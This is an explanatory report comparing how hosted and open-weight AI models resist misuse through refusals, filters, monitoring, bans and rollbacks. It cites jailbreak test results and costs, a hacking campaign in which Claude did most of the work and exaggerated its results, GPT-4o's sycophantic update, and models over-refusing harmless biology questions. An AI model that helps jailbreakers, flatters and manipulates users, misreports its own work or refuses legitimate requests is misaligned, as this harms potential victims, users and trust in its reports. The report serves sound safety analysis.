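The biosecurity group SecureBio tested the two layers separately on GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one test asked the model to help get dangerous DNA orders past DNA suppliers' checks. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests. With the filters on, the service refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without filters. So the filters had been making up for a serious gap in the model's training, and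 after the update either layer could have stopped these requests alone.

Someone who holds a model's weights can remove both the refusals and the filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo the trained safeguards in any model. The user of a hosted model can't remove either and has to get each request past both.

Developers of open models can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, a protection that holds up better after release than refusals or filters. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A developer can also check what its model could do with no safeguards, which is a sensible test because an open model's safety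 depends mostly on what it can't do. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time.

### FAR.AI's test of four hosted models

The most detailed public comparison of hosts is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards. It covers four flagship models, tested in June and July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

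The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The team had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, they first tried every attack on a few requests, then ran only the promising ones on the full set. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the requests in at least one field.

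| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok worked. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. Based on the table, the two strongest models cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok and at least 50 times as much as Gemini.

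The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to about three in 1,000 possible combinations could still work, at the usual 95% confidence level. FAR.AI calculated what an attacker would have to spend if that many did. More failed attacks would have raised the figure, so the bound partly reflects how many attacks FAR.AI ran. The true cost could be $15,000 or a million dollars, or this kind of search might never succeed.

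The results also varied by field. Finding a universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok cost only $24, but even the expert found none for biology. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten for biology. The announcement says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field, but this seems to be a mistake, since the technical report requires success in only one field.

In a sample that people also graded, FAR.AI's automatic grader missed about 24% of real jailbreaks and counted about 2% of failures as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. A bigger limitation is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies work best against well-defended models, but FAR.AI left them out because they would have cost too much to run at this scale.

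Other testers did get past Fable 5. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks the security group 0DIN already knew worked on the model on its first day. 0DIN counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 either, so many of 0DIN's probably work on a narrower range of requests. Both sets of results suggest that Anthropic's safeguards are strong and improving, but "held against every attack" covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried.

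### What skilled attackers manage

The UK AI Security Institute has skilled people write new attacks on AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

However, the Institute found that jailbreaking took much more effort on the newer of two leading models released six months apart. On the older model, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. On the newer one, an expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. The comparison covers only two models and the field that companies defend best, so it is weak evidence about safeguards in general.

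Refusals and filters can protect against some harms much better than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's testing team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. Davies attributes improvements in resistance to companies' investment in specific defences and sees little sign that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. In a public contest that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

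The Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, and the newest hosted models can still be jailbroken. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Their success rate reached 88% on one model, and no model was fully resistant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single attempt involving biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

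Over ten independent attempts, that would mean a 25% chance of at least one success on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 47% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. The second figure is close to the estimate in the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts.

In Gray Swan's contest figures, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (about 26%) broke a model at least once. That share of participants is closer to b in the earlier formula, but it isn't an estimate for any particular host, because contestants were competing for prizes and could look for the weakest of 26 models.

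### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a Chinese open-weight model that DeepSeek also offers through its own API. FAR.AI tested it in May 2026 on requests about weapons, hacking and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request, but that three simple jailbreaks succeeded 99.6% to 100% of the time overall and at least 98% of the time in every field. The most laborious jailbreak took about 150 minutes. The easiest took about 15, because somebody had already posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and it still worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

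Nobody can repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model after release, and Struppek and colleagues present the old jailbreak as an example of that danger. But they ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's API, where the company could have set a filter to catch a jailbreak that was already public. They therefore tested a poorly defended hosted service that happened to run an open-weight model.

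The safeguards would delay an attacker by at most 15 minutes if the weights were on a private computer, because the same jailbreak would still work and nobody would be counting failed attempts.

The table puts these results beside the UK Institute's. The two groups used different requests and standards, so only the large differences mean much.

| Model and type of request | Working time to a universal jailbreak | Tested by |
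|---|---|---|
| Earlier hosted model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Hosted model released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| A hosted model, biological misuse | about 5 hours | Davies |
| The same hosted model, other harms | about 10 minutes | Davies |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its API, all fields | 15 to 150 minutes | Struppek and colleagues |

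### When hosting adds little protection

Every model in the table can be jailbroken, but the best-defended one took about 40 times as much work as the worst-defended, which was a hosted model. A host with weak safeguards, or one that defends a single field well and neglects the others, therefore makes jailbreaking about as easy as an open-weight developer does. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that open-weight models took much less time to jailbreak than well-defended hosted ones, but about the same time as hosted models from less careful companies.

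The earlier estimate of under $200 for removing Llama 2's safety training is also in the same range as the cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 ($58) or Gemini 3.1 Pro ($278). The comparison is rough because retraining a model and searching for a jailbreak are different tasks, but neither costs enough to deter someone with a serious plan.

Some hosted models answer hazardous questions without a jailbreak. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 398 hazardous biology questions and asked 52 models to answer them, without using jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, the most of any model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1%, the most of any open-weight model. But Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12%, so a casual misuser would have been refused more often by an unmodified copy of gpt-oss-120b.

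DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused fewer than 30% of these questions, although it had refused everything that Struppek and colleagues asked directly. This is probably because specialists wrote the BioTIER questions to sound like real research, and some concern work that qualified scientists do legitimately. A model that refuses a terrorist's request may still answer a worrying question about growing viruses. Even among the four best performers, a single topic accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous questions they answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons.

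Hosts with weak defenses can improve them quickly, though. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the hazardous questions in May 2026 and 73.5% in July. Server-side filters produced nearly all of the July refusals and none of the May ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that Z.AI could likewise guard its own service for its open-weight model GLM-5.2, but not the copies that other people run. A weakly defended hosted model is about as easy to misuse today as an open one, but its owner can make it harder to misuse.

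### What a price leaves out

FAR.AI's dollar figures measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, and only one person has to find it. If somebody spent $14,000 on a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and shared it with 1,000 others, it would cost about $14 per person, and the recipients would need little skill to use it. The old DeepSeek jailbreak spread this way. Well-defended hosts therefore depend on learning about shared jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well on hosted models because companies block widely shared ones.

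The figures also apply only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, said that they cover fees for using the models. They therefore leave out the value of the attacker's time, and a novice without the software would probably need much longer. But $14,000 is not much money for a criminal gang or a terrorist group. The search itself may be a better deterrent, because the attacker has to send a company hundreds of requests for help with weapons from an account that the company can trace and close.

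A low price doesn't show that the answers are correct, either. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, wants to grade each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of request it works on, and how easy it is to use. These grades would capture some of what price misses, so a cheap jailbreak that gets one mildly rude answer would rank far below an expensive one that works on every question about nerve agents.

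### Legitimate users who are refused

Strong filters also block legitimate users. BioTIER includes 144 questions that any user should be able to ask, including some on harmless parts of sensitive subjects such as virology. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more hazardous questions than any other model, answered only 76.3%.

The problem was worse with a newer model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous questions in late October 2026 but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.7 answered at least 97% of the harmless questions, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. The harmless questions deliberately include many that sound risky, so an ordinary biology student would get far fewer refusals than these figures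 suggest, though a vaccine researcher might not.

In mid-2026 Anthropic added a filter to Claude Fable 5 to catch one hacking-related jailbreak. According to the security company F5, Anthropic said the filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of tests but also flagged some legitimate coding requests.

Filters have the same rare-case problem as OpenAI's detector for users in distress. Suppose a service gets a million biology questions a day and 100 come from people who mean harm. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That could be justified if the 99 might lead to an epidemic, but it would be hard to justify a similar error rate for phishing, where a blocked email prevents a small loss and businesses send millions of similar legitimate emails. A host can therefore justify much stricter filters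 for biological weapons than for everyday fraud, so hosts will mostly use weaker filters against the large aggregate harms.

Refusals also give honest users a reason to leave. A researcher who keeps hitting a filter may switch to a laxer host or run an open-weight model, and the strict host then loses a customer without making anyone safer. Marshall and colleagues suggest letting verified scientists ask questions that the service refuses to answer for other users. An open-weight developer cannot arrange this for copies it doesn't control.

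The trade-off between refusing hazardous questions and answering harmless ones isn't fixed, either. When Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing many more hazardous questions in 2026, its answers to harmless ones barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of the harmless questions to 56.7% in a week, with almost no change in its refusals of hazardous ones. It still refused more than four in ten of the harmless questions, which SecureBio thinks anyone should be able to ask.

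## Testing monitoring and account bans: which misuse they stop

Every host's filters miss some harmful requests. The host can then limit the damage only by noticing the misuse and acting on it, usually by closing the account. Nobody does this for a model running on a private computer, so monitoring ought to be one of the clearest differences between hosted and open models. How much it achieves in practice depends on six steps.

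### From a stored conversation to a police report

| Step | What has to work | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The host keeps conversations and can link them to a customer | Investigators suspect an account but cannot read what its owner asked |
| Automated flagging | Software picks out suspicious patterns among millions of ordinary conversations | The host hears about the misuse from a victim, a journalist or the police |
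| Human review | Staff judge correctly what a flagged user is doing | Staff dismiss a real threat or punish an innocent customer |
| Ban | The host finds all of the person's accounts and keeps the person out | The same activity resumes under a new name |
| Sharing of indicators | Other companies receive identifying details, such as web addresses, and act on them | The operation carries on elsewhere |
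| Referral to police | The host recognises a danger to life and reports it in time | The police first hear of the account after an attack |

Flagging sometimes fails even at companies that put a lot of work into it. Anthropic discovered only after a tip from outside investigators that a Russian operator was using Claude to produce daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. It then built automated detection for similar operations.

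Sharing information with other companies matters because a ban leaves the operation's websites and social media accounts online. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a bogus think tank. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Removing accounts also works to some extent against misuse of open models, since a social network can remove a fake account whichever model wrote its posts. But somebody has to spot the operation first, and an open model has no host to do that.

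### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented hacking case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it says is a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful breaches and banned accounts as it found them over the following ten days.

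Anthropic doesn't give a start date, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. It says the operators went unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign and were eventually detected because the attack was sustained. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second.

Ten days is long compared with the attacks. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness in a network and break in, and in another it took two to six hours to copy and sort a database. Anthropic also found signs that the operators passed their network access to other teams after the first break-ins. Closing a Claude account does not lock those teams out of the networks, so Anthropic had to warn the victims as well.

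The bans may have protected some of the remaining targets. We can't tell how many, because some attacks would have failed anyway. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes reported stealing passwords that didn't work.

### The influence operations of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian influence operation, both of which had already reached the public.

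The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI placed the operation in the fifth of six categories on a scale of how far such material spreads. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation that high on the scale.

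The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their own superiors, and local researchers who apparently did not know who employed them produced much of what the centre published. So the ban probably did little to stop the centre from publishing. OpenAI's access to the internal reports may have been more useful than the ban, because it let the company expose the centre and inform the authorities.

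The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The articles appeared over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026. That period is only a rough guide to how long detection took, since the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start and OpenAI may have found them some time before its announcement. If each article took at least one harmful use, the operators completed about five times the 20 uses that a ban allowed in the earlier worked example.

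Most of the influence operations that hosts report have done worse. OpenAI says the think-tank campaign it stopped in August 2026 seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Anthropic found that most of the propaganda it traced drew little or no genuine engagement, and in several cases it closed the accounts before they gained an audience. Early bans may be part of the reason. But fake news sites often fail to attract readers even when nobody intervenes, and we can't tell from the hosts' reports how much the bans contributed.

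### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), systems that scan for misuse had detected the account, but OpenAI did not report its owner to the police.

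The first four steps therefore seem to have worked. Staff also discussed the sixth step. The Standard, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do and some wanted to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only when it saw an imminent risk, on the grounds that reporting more people could cause unintended harm. It contacted the police about this user after the shooting.

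The ban also failed. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had announced the attacker's name. The company's systems for stopping banned users from returning had missed the second account.

OpenAI changed its rules on referring accounts to the police. In a letter reported in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, its vice-president Ann O'Leary wrote that the company would report the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI also promised further steps to meet the Canadian government's concerns, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

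We cannot know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to take a report from a chatbot company seriously, find grounds to act and still be paying attention seven months later. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT gave the attacker any practical help. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) describes only "unspecified uses" that raised fears of violent intentions. If the attacker got no such help, even a fully effective ban would have made no difference. The host's one advantage was then that it had a warning it could pass on, which no company would have if someone wrote the same things to a model on a home computer.

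### Long campaigns and single requests

The three cases fit the earlier calculation, in which bans reduce misuse most in long campaigns and least in single uses. The espionage group sent so many requests that it was detected, and bans then stopped it from using Claude against more targets, at least through those accounts. The Iranian case shows how much a ban's effect depends on speed, since a ban that comes 15 months into a 15-month campaign can prevent little of it. At Tumbler Ridge, the harm came from one act that needed no further access to ChatGPT.

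Other operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 cover a wider range.

| Operation | Use of Claude | What the users had already achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps with AI characters posing as people | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |
| Paid network of fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Little sign of real readers |
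| One hacktivist attacking European political parties and media | About a month | Access inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Guidance software, written over many sessions | A rocket test that seems to have failed, and simulation software that works without Claude |
| Grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox | About an hour | A complete application |

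A ban on the dating-app company could prevent much future harm, because the company needed new messages for every new victim. The weapons developers lost less, because they kept the software they had already built. The scientist who wrote the grant lost almost nothing. Anthropic does not accuse the scientist of wanting to hurt anyone, and the research could help people design vaccines. But someone with worse intentions could also finish their work in an hour and no longer need the account.

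AI may weaken bans by shortening attacks. Anthropic describes one criminal who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A few years ago the same attack might have taken several people days, which would have given investigators more time to notice. If attacks get faster but detection doesn't, more of each attack will be over before the account is banned.

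Providers can rely less on bans by blocking harmful requests in real time. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic has added such blocks to its most capable models for activities such as developing ransomware or copying out large amounts of data. These blocks can stop even a single request, but they share the weaknesses of all filters, including sometimes blocking honest customers by mistake.

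### Customers who look like attackers

Companies pay security testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The testers scan for flaws, write code to exploit them and try stolen passwords, much as criminals do. The espionage group mostly used standard open-source testing tools, and Claude treated its requests as defensive work. Testers differ from criminals in having the target's permission, which a host usually can't check from a conversation.

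OpenAI (2025) says it therefore looks at patterns of behaviour, not just isolated exchanges. It isn't obvious which patterns to look for. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score correlated only weakly (below 0.3) with the user's technical skill and with the number of attack techniques used. The espionage group scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users.

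The best single sign of a high-risk user was asking for help with moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 users who did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The gap is fairly small, and fewer than 7% of the banned users asked for this help. The study also covers only accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so we can't learn from it how many honest security testers ask for the same thing. A host would need to know that before banning people for it.

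Anthropic now sends some of this ambiguous work through a verification programme for security professionals. It reached a similar conclusion about biology, where it now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities is to restrict them to trusted users. Two of its cases involved researchers who redesigned toxins, and the filters let most of the work through by design, because the same methods can produce painkillers. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science. If hosts restrict access this way, they will rely on checking who the customer is for much of what monitoring does now.

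### Users who come back and contracts without logs

In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. One of the virologists' projects aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immune defences. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the network the platform relied on. The operator returned within days and was developing the platform again under new identities within weeks.

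Richer organisations can prepare for bans. Anthropic accuses the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. For an organisation like this, a ban adds expense and delay. Most people have fewer spare accounts, but the Tumbler Ridge case shows that one can be enough to get around a ban.

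Strong filters limit what banned users can get if they regain access, even if the host takes weeks to notice. The virologists' platform regained access, but the filters kept blocking its most dangerous requests, so its operator began sending those to other companies' models. Another researcher, who was working on bird flu, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and Anthropic believes these gave the researcher mostly clerical help.

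Some business contracts promise "zero data retention", which means the host does not store the customer's requests or the answers. Firms that handle medical records or trade secrets have good reasons to want this. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, since it doesn't need to store anything. But investigators cannot review earlier requests, so they may miss a pattern that only appears across many of them. The virologists' platform used a service of this kind, and its customers continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. For these customers, a hosted model is much closer to an open one than it looks, because the host can still filter requests and cancel the contract but has few grounds for suspecting anyone.

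Stolen credentials cause a related problem, because the host's logs show the account holder instead of the person misusing the account, and a ban then punishes a victim. The hacktivist in the table used other customers' API keys for the entire month.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

A host could detect more misuse by storing and scanning every conversation and reporting any user it found worrying. But if a detector wrongly flagged just one ChatGPT user in 100,000 each week, it would flag 12,000 people. Human reviewers would then have to read some very private conversations, and a careless referral could send armed police to the home of someone writing a crime novel.

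People also tell chatbots things they would not tell an official, and some who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop asking for help if they expect the host to report what they say. OpenAI's old threshold of imminent risk looks much too high after Tumbler Ridge, but a threshold low enough to catch every future attacker would also include many people who will never hurt anyone. To choose a sensible threshold, OpenAI would need to know how many similar accounts it reviews each year and how many of their owners go on to commit violence.

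Anthropic's reports show how much a host can learn. Its investigators worked out that two suspected hackers were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that one of them had interned at a security company and was applying for a job at another. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. Those decisions seem reasonable, but Anthropic made them without giving the people concerned a say.

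For some users, such as a hospital that keeps patient data on site, the lack of monitoring is a good reason to choose an open model. Anyone who counts monitoring as a benefit of hosting should also count its drawback for these users.

### Why incident counts cannot rank open and hosted models

Counts of published misuse cases do not show that hosted models are more dangerous than open-weight ones. Hosts publish long lists of misuse they have caught on their own services, while developers of open-weight models publish very little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that researchers struggle to track how people use open-weight models because the use is scattered.

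Suppose 10,000 people misuse a hosted model and 10,000 misuse an open one, with equal harm. The host catches 20% of its misusers and publishes one in every hundred of those cases, which makes 20 published cases. Outside investigators trace one in 2,000 of the open model's misusers, which makes five. By these counts, the hosted model looks four times as dangerous. If the host improves its detection and catches 40%, its count doubles to 40, even though it is stopping more misuse. A host that didn't look for misuse would have no cases to publish and would appear safest.

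The same problem affects trends at a single host. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their sample of 832 accounts also leaves out those with too little evidence to classify their methods.

Even for hosted services, the published record is incomplete. The ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker became widely known through a newspaper. Fortune (2026) relays a Reuters report that Russian-speaking criminals used Cursor, a commercial AI coding assistant, to hack into seven companies in 2026. The data came from Gambit Security, an outside security company. Hosts also have reasons to be selective about the cases they publish. Anthropic benefits when readers conclude that its monitoring works and that its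 Chinese competitors steal from it, while a host gains much less from describing a case it missed.

Misuse of open models occasionally shows up in a host's records. Anthropic banned a Chinese military researcher who had used Claude to write software for selecting air-defence targets and had connected that software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic learned about the second model only because the researcher was also using Claude. If the researcher had used only the private model, Anthropic would not have reported the case, and probably no one else would have either.

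A fairer comparison would start with a sample of fraud or break-in victims. Investigators could find out which tools the offenders used and sort the cases by whether they involved hosted models, open models or no AI. The police could do this with computers they seize. This method would still miss offenders who are never caught, but it would not depend on whether a company was monitoring its users.

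### Open models on other companies' servers

A company that serves an open-weight model to customers can monitor its users much as OpenAI does. The company decides whether to do so, and the model's developer may have no say.

In its report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish open-weight models and also host them, of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly passed on almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. One customer, who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military, thought Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing footage of one person from a surveillance archive covering hundreds of cameras. Another was building a tool for a Chinese police department to compare people's movements with police records.

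Moonshot and DeepSeek were able to see these requests first. Perhaps they did not look, or perhaps they saw nothing wrong, since a Chinese company is unlikely to ban the Chinese police. So even when we know that a company could monitor an open model, we know little about whether it will or what it would count as misuse.

A conscientious third-party host can still stop customers who lack the skill or hardware to run the model themselves, and it can warn the police about a threat. But a customer it bans can get the same model elsewhere, whereas someone banned from Claude has to get back in under another identity or settle for a different model.

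## Testing patches and withdrawal: what a provider can undo

A ban affects one customer at a time, but when the fault lies in the model or its filters, a provider has to change the service for many people at once. It can repair a safeguard, for example by training a filter to catch a newly discovered jailbreak. It can also return to an earlier version of the model, restrict access to certain customers or countries, or withdraw the model altogether.

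A company that publishes a model's weights can do all four on its own service, but it has much less power over copies people have already downloaded.

| Act | Example from a hosted model | Open-weight developer's own service | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a safeguard | New filter for Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Only if the person running the copy installs the repair |
| Rolling back a version | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes | Only if that person chooses to go back |
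| Restricting access | Claude Mythos 5, for approved organisations only | Yes | No |
| Withdrawing a model | GPT-4o, removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 | Yes | No |

Taking down the official download page makes a model much harder to get, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but existing copies and modified versions survive. When OpenAI shuts down a hosted model, customers also lose every version they have fine-tuned from it. Tse and colleagues accept that if a developer decides after release that an open model is unacceptably dangerous, the wider ecosystem has to respond. Before release, the developer still has all four powers, which is a reason to hold weights back for a while, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

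### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest example of a rollback is OpenAI's reversal of an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The bad version was therefore in use for about five days, and most users had it for three or four.

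OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the fault. None of the tests that could stop a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of ordinary users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It later suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

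ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI exposed them to the same fault within two days by releasing a single update, and ended the exposure almost as quickly by withdrawing it. A flawed open-weight model spreads more slowly, as people and businesses adopt it, but the developer cannot take it back. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, some people would presumably have kept the sycophantic version, since the trial users liked it.

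A quick rollback doesn't guarantee less total exposure. If everyone used their model daily, four days of a fault among 500 million people would equal about 22 months of the same fault among 3 million. The advantage of hosting is clearer for the same number of users. If nobody could have rolled back the model those 500 million people used, the exposure would have continued for as long as they kept using it.

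A rollback also doesn't fix problems that the restored version already had. In November 2025, people filed seven lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The allegations seem to concern the model in general rather than five days in April. If they are true, restoring the earlier version removed the worst of the flattery but left a serious problem in place.

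### The attempt to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o than to undo an update to it. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts with no notice period (Willison, 2025). Users complained that they had lost models they treated as therapists and friends, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Some cancelled their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for paying customers and promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

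The second attempt succeeded. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, by which time only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. Campaigners objected that this figure was misleading, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and paying users had to switch back to it by hand. The company went ahead anyway, but let business customers keep GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until 3 April. Software developers can still reach two versions of it through the API until 14 January 2027, about 17 months after OpenAI first tried to remove the model from ChatGPT.

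So commercial pressure limits a host's power to withdraw a model, particularly when paying customers have had months to grow attached to it. The sycophantic update had been available for only a few days, and nobody forced OpenAI to bring it back. But the August removal was part of a product launch, not a response to an emergency, so it is weak evidence of what a host would do if a model proved dangerous. OpenAI's current policy promises at least six months' notice for most models but allows a faster shutdown for safety or legal reasons.

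The company also found a way to limit what GPT-4o did in the riskiest conversations while still selling access to it. In September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. OpenAI said this was a safety measure. Some customers were angry because they wanted the model they had chosen.

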